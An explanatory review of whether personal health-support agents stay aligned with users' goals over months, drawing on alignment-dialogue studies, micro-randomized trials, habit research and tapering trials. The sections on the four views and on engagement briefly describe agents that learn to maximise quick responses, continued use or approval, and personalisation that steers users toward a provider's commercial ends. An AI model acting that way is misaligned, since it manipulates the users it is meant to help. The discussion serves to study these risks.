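# Whether personal support agents stay aligned with their users over months of use

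## Personal support agents and what it means for one to be aligned

A personal support agent is software that prompts, advises or acts for one person over time to help with that person's own goals, such as exercising more, drinking less or sleeping better. Most begin with a setup step in which the user says what they want, and then use those answers for weeks or months. Suppose a user named John asks in January for a reminder to run at 7 a.m. three days a week. By April he no longer wants that schedule, but he has not told the agent, so the reminders continue.

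The example of John comes from *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023), which uses it to apply the idea of AI alignment, usually a question about AI systems and humanity at large, to one agent and one user. In their version, John still wants to exercise but is bored with his schedule and would like to add some swimming. An agent that took his missed sessions for lost motivation would misunderstand him.

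Alignment at setup means that the agent's support matches what the user wants when they first configure it. Erosion is any later loss of that match, whether because the user, the agent or the circumstances changed.

### What setup fixes

The simplest support agents are health apps that follow a few fixed rules, such as sending a reminder at seven o'clock on running days. The newest are coaches that run on large language models and keep a memory of earlier conversations. *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, a doctoral dissertation from Delft (Chen, 2026), notes that language models allow open-ended conversation without hand-built scripts, but are hard for developers to steer and may give contradictory answers to similar prompts.

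Every agent of this kind needs a user model, which is what it stores or infers about the user's goals, values, habits and situation. The first version comes from setup and usually covers the goal, a schedule and some permissions (which sensor data the agent may read, when it may interrupt and what it may do unasked). Some agents also ask about values, the reasons behind the goal. These matter because a goal such as going to the gym is often a means to something else. As Chen points out, one person goes to lose weight, another to build muscle and another for the company. A walk with friends is a fair substitute for the person who wants company but a poor one for the person who wants muscle, and an agent that has stored only "gym, three times a week" cannot distinguish between them. Chen and colleagues built a prototype that turns a user's answers into a network of linked facts, updates it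 during the conversation and uses it to choose between suggestions of this sort.

### Three comparisons between agent and user

Chen and colleagues distinguish three comparisons, each of which can reveal a mismatch. The broadest is between the agent's support and what the user needs or wants, and John's seven o'clock reminder is a mismatch of this kind in April. The second is between the user model and the user's view of themselves. The agent has John down as a morning runner, but he now thinks of himself as someone who would rather swim. The third is between what the user does and what the user wants to do, and these differ whenever John stays in bed on a morning when he meant to be out. In a companion paper, *Acquiring Semantic Knowledge for User Model Updates via Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023) give each comparison a role. Fitting support is the purpose,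 an accurate user model is the means, and a gap between actual and desired behaviour is the trigger for asking whether something has gone wrong.

Support can fit a user even when the agent's model of the user is wrong. In one of the team's scenarios, the agent suggests that John cycle to work for his health, and John does cycle, but for the environment. The advice is right only by accident, and it would stop being right if John found a cleaner way to travel that did nothing for his fitness.

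On this account, mismatches arise for three reasons: the agent reasons badly from correct information, it had wrong information about the user from the start, or something has changed since. The change may be in the context (the weather, a birthday party), the user's internal state (stress, mood, tiredness) or the desired behaviour itself. Wrong initial information is a failure of alignment at setup, while a later change causes erosion. Bad reasoning can be either, depending on whether the fault was there on the first day.

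The remedies differ too. Rain and a bad week at work are temporary, so an agent that rewrote John's goals after every wet morning would do more harm than one that waited. A changed goal lasts, so waiting only prolongs the wrong support. The three changes listed all happen to the user or around the user, but agents also change when a company ships an update or the software learns from data. The support can then stop suiting a user whose wishes have stayed the same.

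An agent's sensors can observe what John does, but not what he wants to do or how he sees himself. The evidence an agent is most likely to have is therefore a missed run, which has several possible explanations. John may want to run as much as ever but need a later reminder or more encouragement, in which case the support is at fault. He may have given up running for swimming, in which case the user model is out of date. Or it may have rained and he will run tomorrow, in which case nothing needs correcting. Chen gives the example of Sarah, whose app suggests a run during a meeting, then a workout in heavy rain, then something reasonable on a day when she has no energy for it. She dismisses all three suggestions, and the dismissals look alike in the data. A user's compliance is no easier to interpret, as the example of John's bicycle shows.

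This is why Chen and colleagues give the user the final say on whether a mismatch exists and propose the alignment dialogue, a conversation in which user and agent find the mismatch and correct the user model together.

Even the user's word doesn't settle what an agent should align with. Chen and colleagues borrow a list of candidates from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences as revealed by behaviour, interests, or values. In January, all of these favoured John going for a run at seven. By April, his recorded instruction is still to run, but his behaviour shows a preference for staying in bed, and his interest probably lies in some form of exercise. Chen and colleagues decline to say which should take priority when a momentary wish conflicts with a long-term goal. Anyone measuring whether alignment erodes has to choose, because an agent that lets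 John sleep is following his revealed preference but not his instruction.

### The parts of a just-in-time adaptive intervention

Much of the experimental work on support agents concerns the just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI), a digital programme that uses rules to choose what support to offer and when, based on the user's current situation. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health* describes the aim as providing the right type and amount of support at the right time. JITAIs mostly use "push" support, which is sent without the user asking for it. Users have to look in the app for "pull" support, so it works only for people who notice that they need help.

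*Missing data in microrandomized trials* (Zhang, Dziak and colleagues, 2025) defines six parts of a just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI) and illustrates them with MARS, a phone-based programme for people trying to stop smoking.

| Part | What it is | Example from MARS |
|---|---|---|
| Distal outcome | The long-term result the programme is for | Seven days in a row without smoking by week 12 |
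| Proximal outcome | The short-term response that should lead there | Using a self-control strategy within the past hour |
| Decision points | Moments at which the agent decides whether to offer support | Every two hours of the waking day |
| Tailoring variables | Information that guides the choice | The stress level the user reports |
| Intervention options | The kinds of support on offer, including none | A prompt with an easy strategy, a prompt with a harder one, or no prompt |
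| Decision rule | An if-then statement that links information to options | If stress is high, send a prompt; otherwise send nothing |

The frequency of decision points varies widely. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavior Change in Physiological Health Outcomes* (2024), a systematic review, found eleven studies with a decision point every minute and another eleven with one to several a day. The decision rules vary too. Some are a line or two that a clinician could have written, while others come from AI and control-engineering methods that fit the rule to the individual. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* (2026) reports that this second approach is spreading.

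A JITAI is adaptive only in a narrow sense. It responds to context and internal state, two of the three things that Chen and colleagues say can change. The third, the desired behaviour, is the distal outcome, which the designer sets before the programme sends its first prompt. A programme can therefore adjust to John's stress every two hours and keep pushing him towards a goal he gave up in March.

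### How a micro-randomized trial works

An ordinary randomized trial assigns each person once, to the programme or to a comparison group, and compares the groups at the end. It can show that the programme as a whole works on average, but it provides little evidence about which prompts helped, in what circumstances, or whether they stopped helping in week five. To answer these questions, Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues proposed a different design in *Micro-Randomized Trials* (2015), which randomizes whether each person receives support at each of many decision points. By 2025, Zhang and colleagues had counted more than 80 published studies that discuss or use the design.

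*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) explains it using a trial of activity suggestions from HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive adults to walk.

1. The researchers set five decision points a day for 42 days, or 210 per person. They placed them around the commutes, lunch, mid-afternoon and the end of dinner, when earlier data showed people's step counts varying most. Each participant chose the exact times at the start.
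2. At each decision point the phone checked whether a suggestion would be appropriate. It sent nothing if the person seemed to be driving, was already walking, had been active within the past 90 seconds, or had switched suggestions off for a few hours.
3. If a suggestion was appropriate, the software drew lots. It sent a suggestion to walk with probability 0.3, a suggestion to get up and move briefly with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.4.
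4. A wristband counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. The team thought that 15 minutes would leave too little time to act on a suggestion and that an hour would let in too much unrelated walking.
5. The analysts compared the moments that drew a suggestion with the moments that drew none, both between people and within the same person.

The design is efficient because it compares each person with themselves, many times over, with and without a suggestion. Klasnja and colleagues had planned a 0.4 chance of a suggestion, about two a day, to limit burden, the effort and annoyance that support imposes on the user. Qian and colleagues add a second reason for restraint, habituation, which is a weaker response to a prompt because it has been repeated. Pilot testing then showed that people left their phones in bags and coats and missed about one suggestion a day. Klasnja's team raised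 the chance to 0.6 so that people would see roughly two of three daily suggestions.

The same scheme suits other kinds of support. Every day for 60 days, the trial in *Personalizing digital mental health* (2026) randomly selected one of six kinds of text message or no message, and one of three times of day. It asked people to rate their mood three hours later.

What such a trial estimates is the causal excursion effect: the average difference that giving support at one decision point makes, with the trial's own rule followed up to that point. In symbols, for decision point t,

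β(t) = E[ Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Iₜ = 1 ]

Here Y is the proximal outcome, such as steps in the next half hour. Āₜ₋₁ is the person's earlier random assignments, and the 1 or 0 after it means support or no support now. Iₜ = 1 restricts the average, E, to people for whom a suggestion is appropriate at that moment. Nobody can observe both values of Y for one person, because John at lunchtime either receives the prompt or does not. Random assignment solves this problem on average by making the prompted and unprompted moments alike in everything else.

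An invented example shows what the formula averages over. At lunchtime on day 30, people who still read their prompts walk 280 steps after receiving one and 220 without one, a difference of 60. People who have stopped reading them walk 220 either way. If 80 in 100 participants still read their prompts, the average effect is 0.8 × 60 = 48 steps. If the trial had sent prompts far more often during the first 29 days, and only 20 in 100 still read them, the average effect of the same prompt at the same hour would be 0.2 × 60 = 12 steps.

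The word "excursion" reflects this dependence on the past, because the effect measures a single departure from a given schedule. Qian and colleagues contrast a prompt every other day with four a day, and warn that people on the heavier schedule may disengage until the effect is close to zero. A small effect late in a trial may therefore mean that the message was poor or that people had already received too many good ones. Analysts can also let the effect vary with the day of the study. For example, an effect that started at 50 steps and fell by half a step a day would be 30 steps on day 40.

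These trials have two limits as evidence about months of use. First, they tend to be short. The randomized phase of MARS lasted ten days and that of HeartSteps six weeks, and even the trial of BariFit, a programme for people recovering from weight-loss surgery, lasted only 120 days. Second, data go missing. Zhang and colleagues point out that if people under stress both ignore the advice and skip the survey about it, the remaining answers come too often from moments when the advice was well received, and the effect looks larger than it is.

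### Engagement and benefit

An excursion effect on steps in the next half hour does not show that heart health will improve. Qian and colleagues give several reasons why a real proximal (short-term) gain may never lead to a distal (long-term) one. The gain may be too small, the designers may have been wrong about how the proximal outcome affects the distal one, or people may compensate for a walk the phone suggested by walking less for the rest of the day.

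Engagement, meaning how much and how often a person uses the agent, is even further away. Some trials openly try to increase it, for good reason. SARA, an app that collected daily reports from young people who drank heavily or used cannabis, tested whether inspirational quotes and rewards such as memes would get them to fill in its surveys, without which there would have been no data. *Optimizing Engagement with Digital Mental Health Resources* (2026) describes planned trials of ways to keep visitors to a mental-health screening website from leaving partway.

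Engagement with a support agent is at most a means to helping the user. Someone can open a drinking app every evening and still drink as much as before, or delete a running app because it has helped them make running a habit. Attrition, the loss of users over time, therefore does not count against an agent until we know why they left. Chen and colleagues also cite Marijn Sax's argument that the techniques used to personalise a health app can steer its users towards the provider's commercial ends.

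### Four views of what happens after setup

The first view is that the agent will mostly stay aligned if setup captures the right goal and a plan that suits the user. The second is that the agent must keep asking the user, because goals and circumstances change and only the user can say how. The third is that the agent should learn from what the user does, since behaviour provides new evidence every day without the need for questions. The fourth is that adaptation can itself make the agent work against the user's goals, if it learns to increase quick responses, continued use or approval.

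These views differ on several factual questions. One is how often people's goals change within a few months, as opposed to their moods or circumstances. Another is whether behaviour can reveal such a change, since a missed run has many possible explanations. The views also differ on whether prompts and questions tire people out faster than they help, and whether the short-term signals an agent can learn from continue to reflect the result the user wanted.

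Chen and colleagues suggest that users want support that is correct, takes little effort and protects their privacy, but that it is difficult, if not impossible, for an agent to be correct without tracking people or questioning them. Questions take effort to answer, and learning from behaviour reduces privacy. Relying on setup takes little effort and intrudes little on privacy, so it is the best option if John still wants in April what he wanted in January.

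## The view that a good start does most of the work

Suppose John answers the setup questions carefully in January, and the agent supports him closely through his first weeks of running. By April he may be running by habit, so an outdated reminder does him little harm. He probably still wants what he first wanted from running, such as better health, even if he would now choose a different hour. The case for a good start depends on habits replacing reminders and on values changing more slowly than schedules. If both hold, an agent needs a careful setup, some weeks of intensive support and a way to reduce its support afterwards.

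### How long habits take to form

In psychology, a habit is a behaviour that a familiar cue triggers with little thought. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how far they agree that they do the behaviour automatically. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviews 20 studies of health habits. It reports that early repetitions add more automaticity than later ones, which favours concentrating support at the start. It also reports that habits grow stronger when people choose them for themselves, which favours a careful setup.

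Only four of the 20 studies measured how long a habit took to form. The median was 59 days in a study of healthy eating and 66 days in a study that mixed eating, drinking water and exercise. Daily stretching took a mean of 106 days to become a habit for people who stretched in the morning and 154 days for those who stretched in the evening. Individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. In the healthy-eating study, only 23% of participants reached the threshold for a habit, so the 59-day median seems to describe the minority who succeeded.

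Exercise habits may take longer to form than these medians suggest. Caltech's *no magic number for time it takes to form habits* summarises an analysis of entry records from more than 30,000 gym members. The gym habit took about six months to form on average, compared with a few weeks for handwashing among hospital workers. *A Longitudinal Study Examining Physical Activity Habit Formation* (McAlpine, Liddelow and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 people who wanted to exercise more during the COVID-19 lockdowns. Each chose a cue, such as getting out of bed, and reported on their habit every two days. After 12 weeks, the average habit score had risen only from 2.82 to 3.34 on a seven-point scale. These 41 were the more persistent of the 91 people who signed up, because the analysis excluded anyone who answered fewer than half the surveys.

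Better planning at the start might speed this up. An implementation intention is a plan that ties an action to a specific cue, such as "after breakfast I will go for a walk". In a preliminary study, *Reinforcing implementation intentions with imagery increases physical activity habit strength and behaviour*, people who made such plans and also pictured themselves carrying them out had stronger exercise habits after three weeks, and kept them at a follow-up 12 weeks later. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes a good setup will be enough. But a plan has to be carried out many times to become a habit, and many app users do not get that far. *The Usage Effects, Effect Modifiers, and Experiences of a Web-Based App* reports on an app for building healthy habits whose median user opened it on 5.5 days in three months and recorded 22 repetitions, spread over about five behaviours.

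Reminders can get in the way of a habit. *Smartphone-based study reminders can be a double-edged sword* (Nobbe, Breitwieser and colleagues, 2024) reports a 36-day study of 85 pupils aged 10 to 12. Some pupils got a reminder to study vocabulary on about 16 of the days, and the others got none. The reminded pupils studied on 69% of the days with a reminder and 60% of the days without one, while the pupils who never got reminders studied on 71% of days. The reminders had not added any studying, and pupils had apparently learned to wait for them. The reminded pupils' studying on reminder-free days seemed to fall further as the weeks went on, although that trend was not statistically significant. Children studying vocabulary differ from adults taking up running, but the result shows why prompted behaviour is poor evidence that a habit is forming.

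### Values last longer than plans

The second expectation has firmer support. Values are the broad things people consider important, such as security, achievement or helping others. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, measured the values of 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart, and found that the values people considered more important tended to be more stable. So if an agent asks John for his main reason for running, his answer is unlikely to change by April.

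Over longer periods the figures look less reassuring, but they overstate lasting change. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* followed adults for 12 years and correlated their scores on each value between surveys. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. The average was about 0.53 between neighbouring surveys, one to three years apart, and 0.44 across the full 12 years. If all the movement between surveys had been lasting and independent change, the correlation would have fallen to about 0.02 over the six intervals. Much of the movement must therefore have been temporary or measurement error. Young adults' values are less stable. In the German panel of *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, the correlation for conservation values (tradition, conformity and security) rose from 0.46 when participants were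 in their twenties and early thirties to 0.72 by their forties.

Broad personal goals can be steady too. *Patients' goals when initiating long-acting injectable buprenorphine treatment for opioid use disorder* found that from one interview to the next, patients mostly repeated aims such as being drug-free or reconnecting with family.

Practical goals, by contrast, can change from month to month. Berg, Mansfield and colleagues (2024), in *Goal change and goal achievement for emerging adults*, studied 29 young adults with type 1 diabetes who set a goal with a coach each month, such as eating three meals a day on four days a week. Only 7% kept the same goal from the first session to the second, and 23% from the second to the third. Most changes made the goal more complex, for example by adding exercise to a food goal, and changing goals didn't make people less likely to meet them. Because participants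 were invited to adjust their goal at each session, they probably changed goals more often than someone using an app alone would. They also presumably still wanted to manage their diabetes, even as they changed how they went about it.

Values change more slowly than schedules, but that helps an agent only if it bases its support on the user's values. A reminder to run at seven is based on John's schedule, and even an agent that has stored his reasons for running still needs a way to learn that running no longer suits him.

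### The distal causal excursion effect

Whether early support has lasting effects is a question about the distal outcome, and the causal excursion effect described earlier covers only the proximal one. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, extends it to a result measured at the end of a trial. The distal causal excursion effect compares two versions of the whole study that differ at a single decision point, t. In one, the person gets a prompt at t if they are eligible for one. In the other, they get none. At every other decision point, before and after, the trial's usual random rule applies:

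τ(t) = E[ Y(D, dₜ = 1) − Y(D, dₜ = 0) ]

Here Y is the final outcome, D is the trial's rule for the whole study, and dₜ = 1 or 0 replaces that rule at point t with "prompt if eligible" or "do not prompt". Random assignment makes it possible to estimate this from the data:

τ(t) = E(Iₜ) × E[ E(Y | Hₜ, Iₜ = 1, Aₜ = 1) − E(Y | Hₜ, Iₜ = 1, Aₜ = 0) | Iₜ = 1 ]

Hₜ is everything recorded about the person before the draw, Aₜ is the draw, and Iₜ = 1 means the person was eligible. The part in square brackets is the difference in final outcomes between eligible people with similar histories who did and did not draw a prompt. The formula averages that difference and multiplies it by the share of people who were eligible. If the average difference were 100 steps and 80% were eligible, the effect would be 80 steps.

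Because the study continues after t, the effect includes everything the prompt changes later. Those changes could be helpful, such as a growing habit, or harmful. In Qian's example of burden, two prompts in a row achieve less than they would separately. If a prompt adds β steps by itself, each pair of consecutive prompts loses α steps, and the chance of a prompt at each point is p, then a prompt in the middle of the study has an effect of β − 2αp, since it can form a pair with the prompt before it and the one after. With β = 50 and α = 20, the effect is 42 steps if prompts are rare (p = 0.2) and 26 if they are frequent (p = 0.6).

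Similarly, a prompt can reduce later activity by making people ineligible for further prompts. Suppose a morning prompt adds 50 steps but annoys some people so much that they switch suggestions off, and the share eligible in the evening falls by 25 percentage points. If an evening prompt adds 40 steps and the trial sends one with probability 0.6, the morning prompt reduces evening steps by an average of 40 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 6, so its net effect is 44 steps. An analysis of only the half hour after the morning prompt would miss that reduction.

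### What the HeartSteps data show

Qian applied the method to the six-week HeartSteps trial described earlier, which had 37 participants and five decision points a day. Qian asked how much a suggestion in weeks 1 to 5 changed the distal outcome, a person's average daily step count in week 6. This was a rough measure of whether they had formed a habit of being active.

Averaged over those five weeks, one suggestion raised the week 6 count by an estimated 69 steps a day (95% confidence interval −107 to 245). Qian then let the effect change linearly over the study. The estimated effect of the first suggestion was 344 steps a day (−74 to 761), and it changed by −3.4 steps with each later decision point (−7.5 to 0.7). At that rate, the estimate reaches zero about 101 decision points after the first (344 ÷ 3.4), at the start of day 21.

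In a more flexible model, which let the effect curve from day to day, the effect rose during the first week, peaked at the end of it and fell below zero around the end of week 2, about a week sooner than in the straight-line model. In both models the suggestions were useful early on, but the effect was greatest on the first day in the straight-line model and on the seventh in the flexible one.

Qian concludes that programmes should put more of their support near the beginning. This is a reasonable guess and fits the finding that early repetitions build habits fastest, but the evidence for it is weak. All three intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no lasting effect and with no decline. The estimates are this uncertain because the trial randomized thousands of moments but has only one week 6 average per person, or 37 outcomes in total.

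The size of the early estimate is another reason for caution. On the straight line, the average effect in week 1 is about 286 steps a day per decision point. With 35 decision points and a 0.6 chance of a suggestion at each, adding the effects would mean that the first week's suggestions led to about 6,000 extra steps a day a month later, or roughly an hour of walking. These effects need not add up, since each assumes the usual schedule at all other points. But a total that large suggests that the true early effect is well below 344.

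Even a precise estimate would not have shown that people could do without the agent, because the suggestions continued through week 6. Qian notes that the result might have been different if the suggestions had stopped after week 5. Week 6 also ends on day 42, before the typical person in the habit studies had formed a habit. A decline in the effect of later suggestions could mean that people had become active enough not to need them or that they had stopped paying attention. Klasnja and colleagues had earlier found that the effect on steps in the next half hour also fell during the trial, which fits either explanation.

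### Tapering, and what remains after support ends

Tapering means reducing support in planned steps, so that the user takes over while some help is still available. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* calls this "scaffold then fade" and recommends telling users well in advance what will change and what will remain. *A phase II RCT and economic analysis of three exercise delivery methods* gives a schedule for men with prostate cancer. Supervised exercise sessions fall to two a week in month five and one in month six, and the men replace the dropped sessions with ones they do on their own. Those who train at home hear from a health coach weekly for four months and then every two weeks.

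Tapering also reduces the harm that erosion can do, because an agent that messages John only once a month by April has few chances to send him a bad message.

Stopping support suddenly can show how little has become habitual. In *Insights on Designing the MINT (Micro-Interventions for Navigating Tension) Chatbot System*, five researchers tried their own stress-management chatbot and switched off all its reminders at the start of week 4. Within two days, four of them had practically stopped using it. The fifth kept using the breathing and walking techniques without the chatbot, which is the aim of tapering support. Patients in *Participant perspectives of a telehealth trial* said their progress slowed when their four months of weight-loss calls and texts ended, and many suggested reducing the contact gradually.

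*Get Healthy, Stay Healthy* (Fjeldsoe, Goode and colleagues, 2019) is the closest thing to a randomized test of stepping down support. Of 228 people who had finished a six-month telephone coaching programme, half got six more months of support by text message and the rest got no further contact. Six months after the last text, the text group was still doing 25 minutes more moderate-to-vigorous activity a week than the control group (95% CI 5.8 to 44.0). But once the texts stopped, people regained weight about as fast as the control group had after coaching, so the texts seem only to have delayed the regain.

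This is good evidence that a gain in activity can outlast support, but weaker evidence for relying on setup. The text group received a year of support in total, so the benefit may have come from the extra time rather than the gentler ending. A coach also phoned each person halfway through the texts to update their goals and preferences.

Shorter programmes have done less well. In *Long-Term and Transfer Effects of an Action Control Intervention in Overweight Couples*, people who received texts for 14 days met the activity guideline on 34% of days during those two weeks and the next two, against 22% in the control group, but the groups no longer differed six months after the start. In *Text Messaging for Exercise Promotion in Older Adults From an Upper-Middle-Income Country*, older adults who received texts for 12 weeks exercised 3.7 times a week during that period, against 2.5 for those who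 received none. Twelve weeks after the texts ended, the figures were 3.1 and 2.3, and the difference was no longer significant.

*Post-intervention durability of standalone digital behavior change interventions for physical activity* (Zeng, Li and Zhang, 2026) pooled 13 trials of programmes delivered mainly by app, website or wearable device. The effect was 0.14 standard deviations just after the programmes ended and 0.13 (95% CI −0.01 to 0.26) at the longest follow-up. The gains did not clearly fade, but they were small to begin with. In many of the trials, it was unclear whether people had kept access to the app or website, so some of the support may never have ended.

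A taper that starts in week nine for everyone would suit the median person in the habit studies but come too soon for many others, including most new gym members. The agent can't choose John's starting date just by counting his runs, because *Exercise Habits in Older Adults* warns that regular exercise is not proof of automaticity. It suggests reducing support gradually while checking, among other things, how much conscious effort a person still needs to get started. John's phone can record that he ran this morning, but the agent would have to ask him how hard it was to get out of the door.

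## The view that the agent must keep asking the user

Another reason for the agent to ask is that people use a support agent because they want to behave differently, so their current behaviour is a poor guide to what they want. If John stays in bed most mornings in January, software that infers his wishes from his actions will conclude that he likes staying in bed, even though he set up the agent to help him get up. Chen and colleagues raise this objection to inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which software observes what people do and works out which goals would explain it. They argue that such data cover past and present behaviour but not the future behaviour the user hopes for.

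People who hold this view conclude that the user's own words should be the agent's main source of information about the user's goals and values. They also conclude that the agent must keep asking the user, because some mismatch is inevitable over long use.

Chen and colleagues see two further advantages. An agent that talks about goals and values can explain its advice in the same terms, which users may find easier to follow than the statistical features inside a learned model. Asking directly also leaves less room for manipulation, which works by getting around a person's decision-making. This depends on who writes the questions, since a company can pressure people in conversation too. Chen and colleagues warn that emotional moments can leave users open to undue influence.

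### An alignment dialogue step by step

Chen gives a short example with Sarah, the user whose app suggests exercise at bad moments.

1. Sarah dismisses a suggestion to go for a run, which triggers the dialogue.
2. The agent asks why she did not run that afternoon. She answers that she was too stressed after work and wanted something lighter.
3. The agent adds her answer to the user model.
4. The agent uses the updated model to choose more suitable activities in future.

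A dialogue can also start when the user complains, as John does about his schedule, or when the agent makes a regular check-in. In the fuller scheme that Chen and colleagues propose, the user and agent first discuss what to do now, such as moving the run to another day, and the agent may try to persuade the user to go after all. The agent asks about deeper motives only if it needs to.

The third step is the hardest because Sarah's answer could support several updates. If she just couldn't face a run that day, the agent should leave her goals alone. If she prefers light exercise whenever work is stressful, it should store that as a condition. If she is losing interest in running, she may need a new goal. The agent can find out which is true only by asking a follow-up question. In John's case it takes two, one to rule out lost motivation and another to learn about the swimming.

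### How people reacted to the questions

Chen and colleagues showed written dialogues to 13 adults, whose average age was 26, in two online focus groups. The participants imagined themselves as John, the agent's user, in six scenarios. In four of them, his plan no longer suited him because of rain, his mood, a birthday party or a change in the activities he wanted. In another, the agent's advice to cycle was right only by accident, and in the last it kept pushing exercise after he had refused several times. The dialogues varied in how deeply the agent questioned John, how it reacted when he did not follow his plan, and who started the conversation.

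Most participants preferred that the agent not probe. They found its follow-up questions about values annoying or irrelevant, even if they understood the purpose. One participant said that a question about whether health mattered more than comfort "just gives me guilt". Others felt judged when the agent described food as unhealthy, or punished when it proposed a "bland diet" to balance things out.

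Participants also found it weird when the agent asked whether a missed session was a one-off, but an agent badly needs to ask this to tell temporary changes from lasting ones.

Participants liked the agent to offer an alternative instead of accepting a missed session, and they wanted it to start the conversation as long as they could give input. Their preferences varied, however. One participant wanted the agent to ask about exercise every time, even on days when they were tired, while another thought it should move the session to a better day without asking. A third would uninstall an agent that carried on after a clear request to stop.

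A study of thirteen young adults reading scripts cannot show how common these reactions are. Chen and colleagues also don't know why participants reacted badly to the questions about values. The questions may have been too abstract, come too early or sounded like demands for a justification. But the reaction is awkward for Chen and colleagues, because values are among the things they most want an agent to learn through conversation.

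### Open questions and multiple choice

A larger experiment tested whether the form of the question matters. Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025), in *Why don’t you do what you said you would?*, recruited 234 people online, most of them under 35. Each person named a health goal and three situations in which they might not keep to it. A scripted chatbot then asked about one of these situations in one of three formats, with both the situation and the format chosen at random.

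In the "why" format, the chatbot asked four broad questions: what influenced the participant's choice, why that was important, what feeling it gave them, and why. In the set-topic format, it asked three open questions, about social circumstances, other circumstances and personal values. The multiple-choice format covered the same three topics but offered lists of answers. At the end, the chatbot summarised the participant's reasons for missing the goal, and the participant rated the summary and the conversation.

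| Format | Conversation (1–7) | Completeness of summary (1–5) | Accuracy of summary (1–5) | Pride in achievement (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open "why" questions | 4.13 | 4.12 | 4.03 | 2.57 |
| Open questions on set topics | 4.37 | 4.17 | 4.06 | 2.89 |
| Multiple choice | 4.41 | 3.78 | 3.96 | 2.90 |

People who chose from lists were less likely to feel that the summary covered all their reasons. People who got the "why" questions enjoyed the conversation less and felt less pride, perhaps because the questions seemed to challenge the worth of their goal. The format had no clear effect on accuracy, shame or guilt.

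Chen, whose dissertation includes the experiment, describes a trade-off between completeness and ease, but the averages suggest that designers can avoid much of it. Open questions on set topics did about as well as multiple choice on ratings of the conversation, and about as well as "why" questions on completeness. The differences are also small, at less than 0.4 of a point. Participants whose education had stopped at high school may be an exception. They gave the set-topic conversation 4.25 on average and the multiple-choice one 4.55, though these averages come from only 24 and 30 people.

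Later questions also produced less new information. In the "why" format, 83% of replies to the first question contained something the participant had not already mentioned, but only 27% of replies to the fourth did. In the set-topic format, 51% of replies to the question that asked directly about values contained something new, and 30% of those mentioned a value, so only about 15% of replies added anything about the person's values. For the question about social circumstances, the figure was about 39% (48% of the 82% that contained something new). That question came first, when participants had said less, which probably explains part of the gap.

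### What health experts thought

Chen also presented the idea to five health experts in one group session. Four were senior scientists in personalised health, two of whom worked part-time as healthcare professionals. The fifth was a researcher who analysed health data with machine learning. They discussed a storyboard about a man with type 2 diabetes who has logged no exercise for five days. The agent asks why and learns that his family has been visiting. A few weeks later, it finds his grandson's birthday in his calendar and suggests that he ask his doctor's assistant how to enjoy the party and still manage his diet.

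The experts thought such an agent could be useful between appointments. General practitioners (GPs) see a patient with type 2 diabetes only three or four times a year, for about 15 minutes each time, and they often don't explore the patient's values because they lack the time and training. The experts were most interested in short summaries of what the agent had learned, limited for GPs to what affects medical decisions.

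The professionals also worried that a rigid script might miss important information, because real consultations start from one topic and develop from there. They had privacy concerns about the agent passing information to a GP, and they were sceptical about letting it suggest treatments. No patient had used the system, so the session shows what professionals might want from an agent but not whether patients would keep answering its questions.

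### How an answer becomes part of the user model

The prototype mentioned earlier, which Chen and colleagues built for people with type 2 diabetes, stores answers in a knowledge graph. This is a network of short statements, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. If a user called Pedro tells the agent "I love walking", the software turns his sentence into this entry:

Pedro – like – walking

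The entry goes into Pedro's own graph, which also includes his blood sugar, his weight, his values and his doctor's recommendations. A separate graph holds general medical knowledge about diabetes, including which treatments suit which kinds of patient.

The reasoning component uses the two graphs in turn. Suppose it compares Pedro's health data with the medical knowledge and finds that he needs more physical activity. Going to the gym or taking a walk would provide that, so it checks Pedro's graph for anything that favours one, finds that he likes walking and suggests a walk. If information is missing or contradictory, the design allows the agent to ask another question or hold back its advice.

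The main attraction of this kind of user model is that people can read it. In principle, Pedro could trace a bad suggestion to the entry that caused it and correct that entry, which would be very hard to do with the numerical weights of a learned model.

A readable entry can still go out of date. "Pedro – like – walking" has no date, and it looks the same whether Pedro has loved walking all his life or had a pleasant stroll that afternoon. The prototype can store a conversation's context with the fact, and if Pedro later said he no longer liked walking, the reasoning component would have a contradiction to resolve. But if his knee starts to hurt and he doesn't mention it, the entry stays the same and the agent keeps suggesting walks, for a reason it can explain clearly but that no longer holds.

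Chen and colleagues have demonstrated the prototype at a conference and propose testing it with simulated users. The demonstration shows that the components work together, but not that people receive better advice.

### What asking costs

Asking users questions can introduce errors as well as correct them, because the answers are sometimes mistaken or vague. In the experiment on question formats, about 15% of replies to the "why" questions explained why the person had set the goal, when the chatbot was asking why they might miss it. One participant who would miss the gym because of illness chose "contact frequency" from the list of social factors. Some of the situations people described were too vague to act on, such as "I don't have time". Chen also notes that when researchers ask people directly about their values, the answers can be incomplete or hypothetical and may not match what people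 actually do. *Misalignment in semantic user model elicitation via conversational agents* (Berka, Balata and colleagues, 2022) studied mismatches that arise while an agent builds a user model through conversation, in this case to help visually impaired people navigate.

Answering questions also takes effort, which adds up over months. If John plans three runs a week for 13 weeks and misses a third of them, an agent that asks four questions after each missed run will ask him 52 in total. The experiment covered a single conversation about one situation, so it cannot show how carefully people would answer in a tenth conversation.

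Guilt may put people off answering the agent's questions more than the time it takes. People prone to shame reported more shame and guilt after the conversation, whichever format they got. Chen and colleagues did not measure these emotions beforehand, so they cannot tell whether the chatbot caused them. But an agent that asks about every missed goal will keep reminding such people of their failures.

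The agent also cannot question users who have deleted the app. It must rely on those who stayed to learn what users want, and they may well be the people it suited best. Badly timed questions could make this worse by driving more users away.

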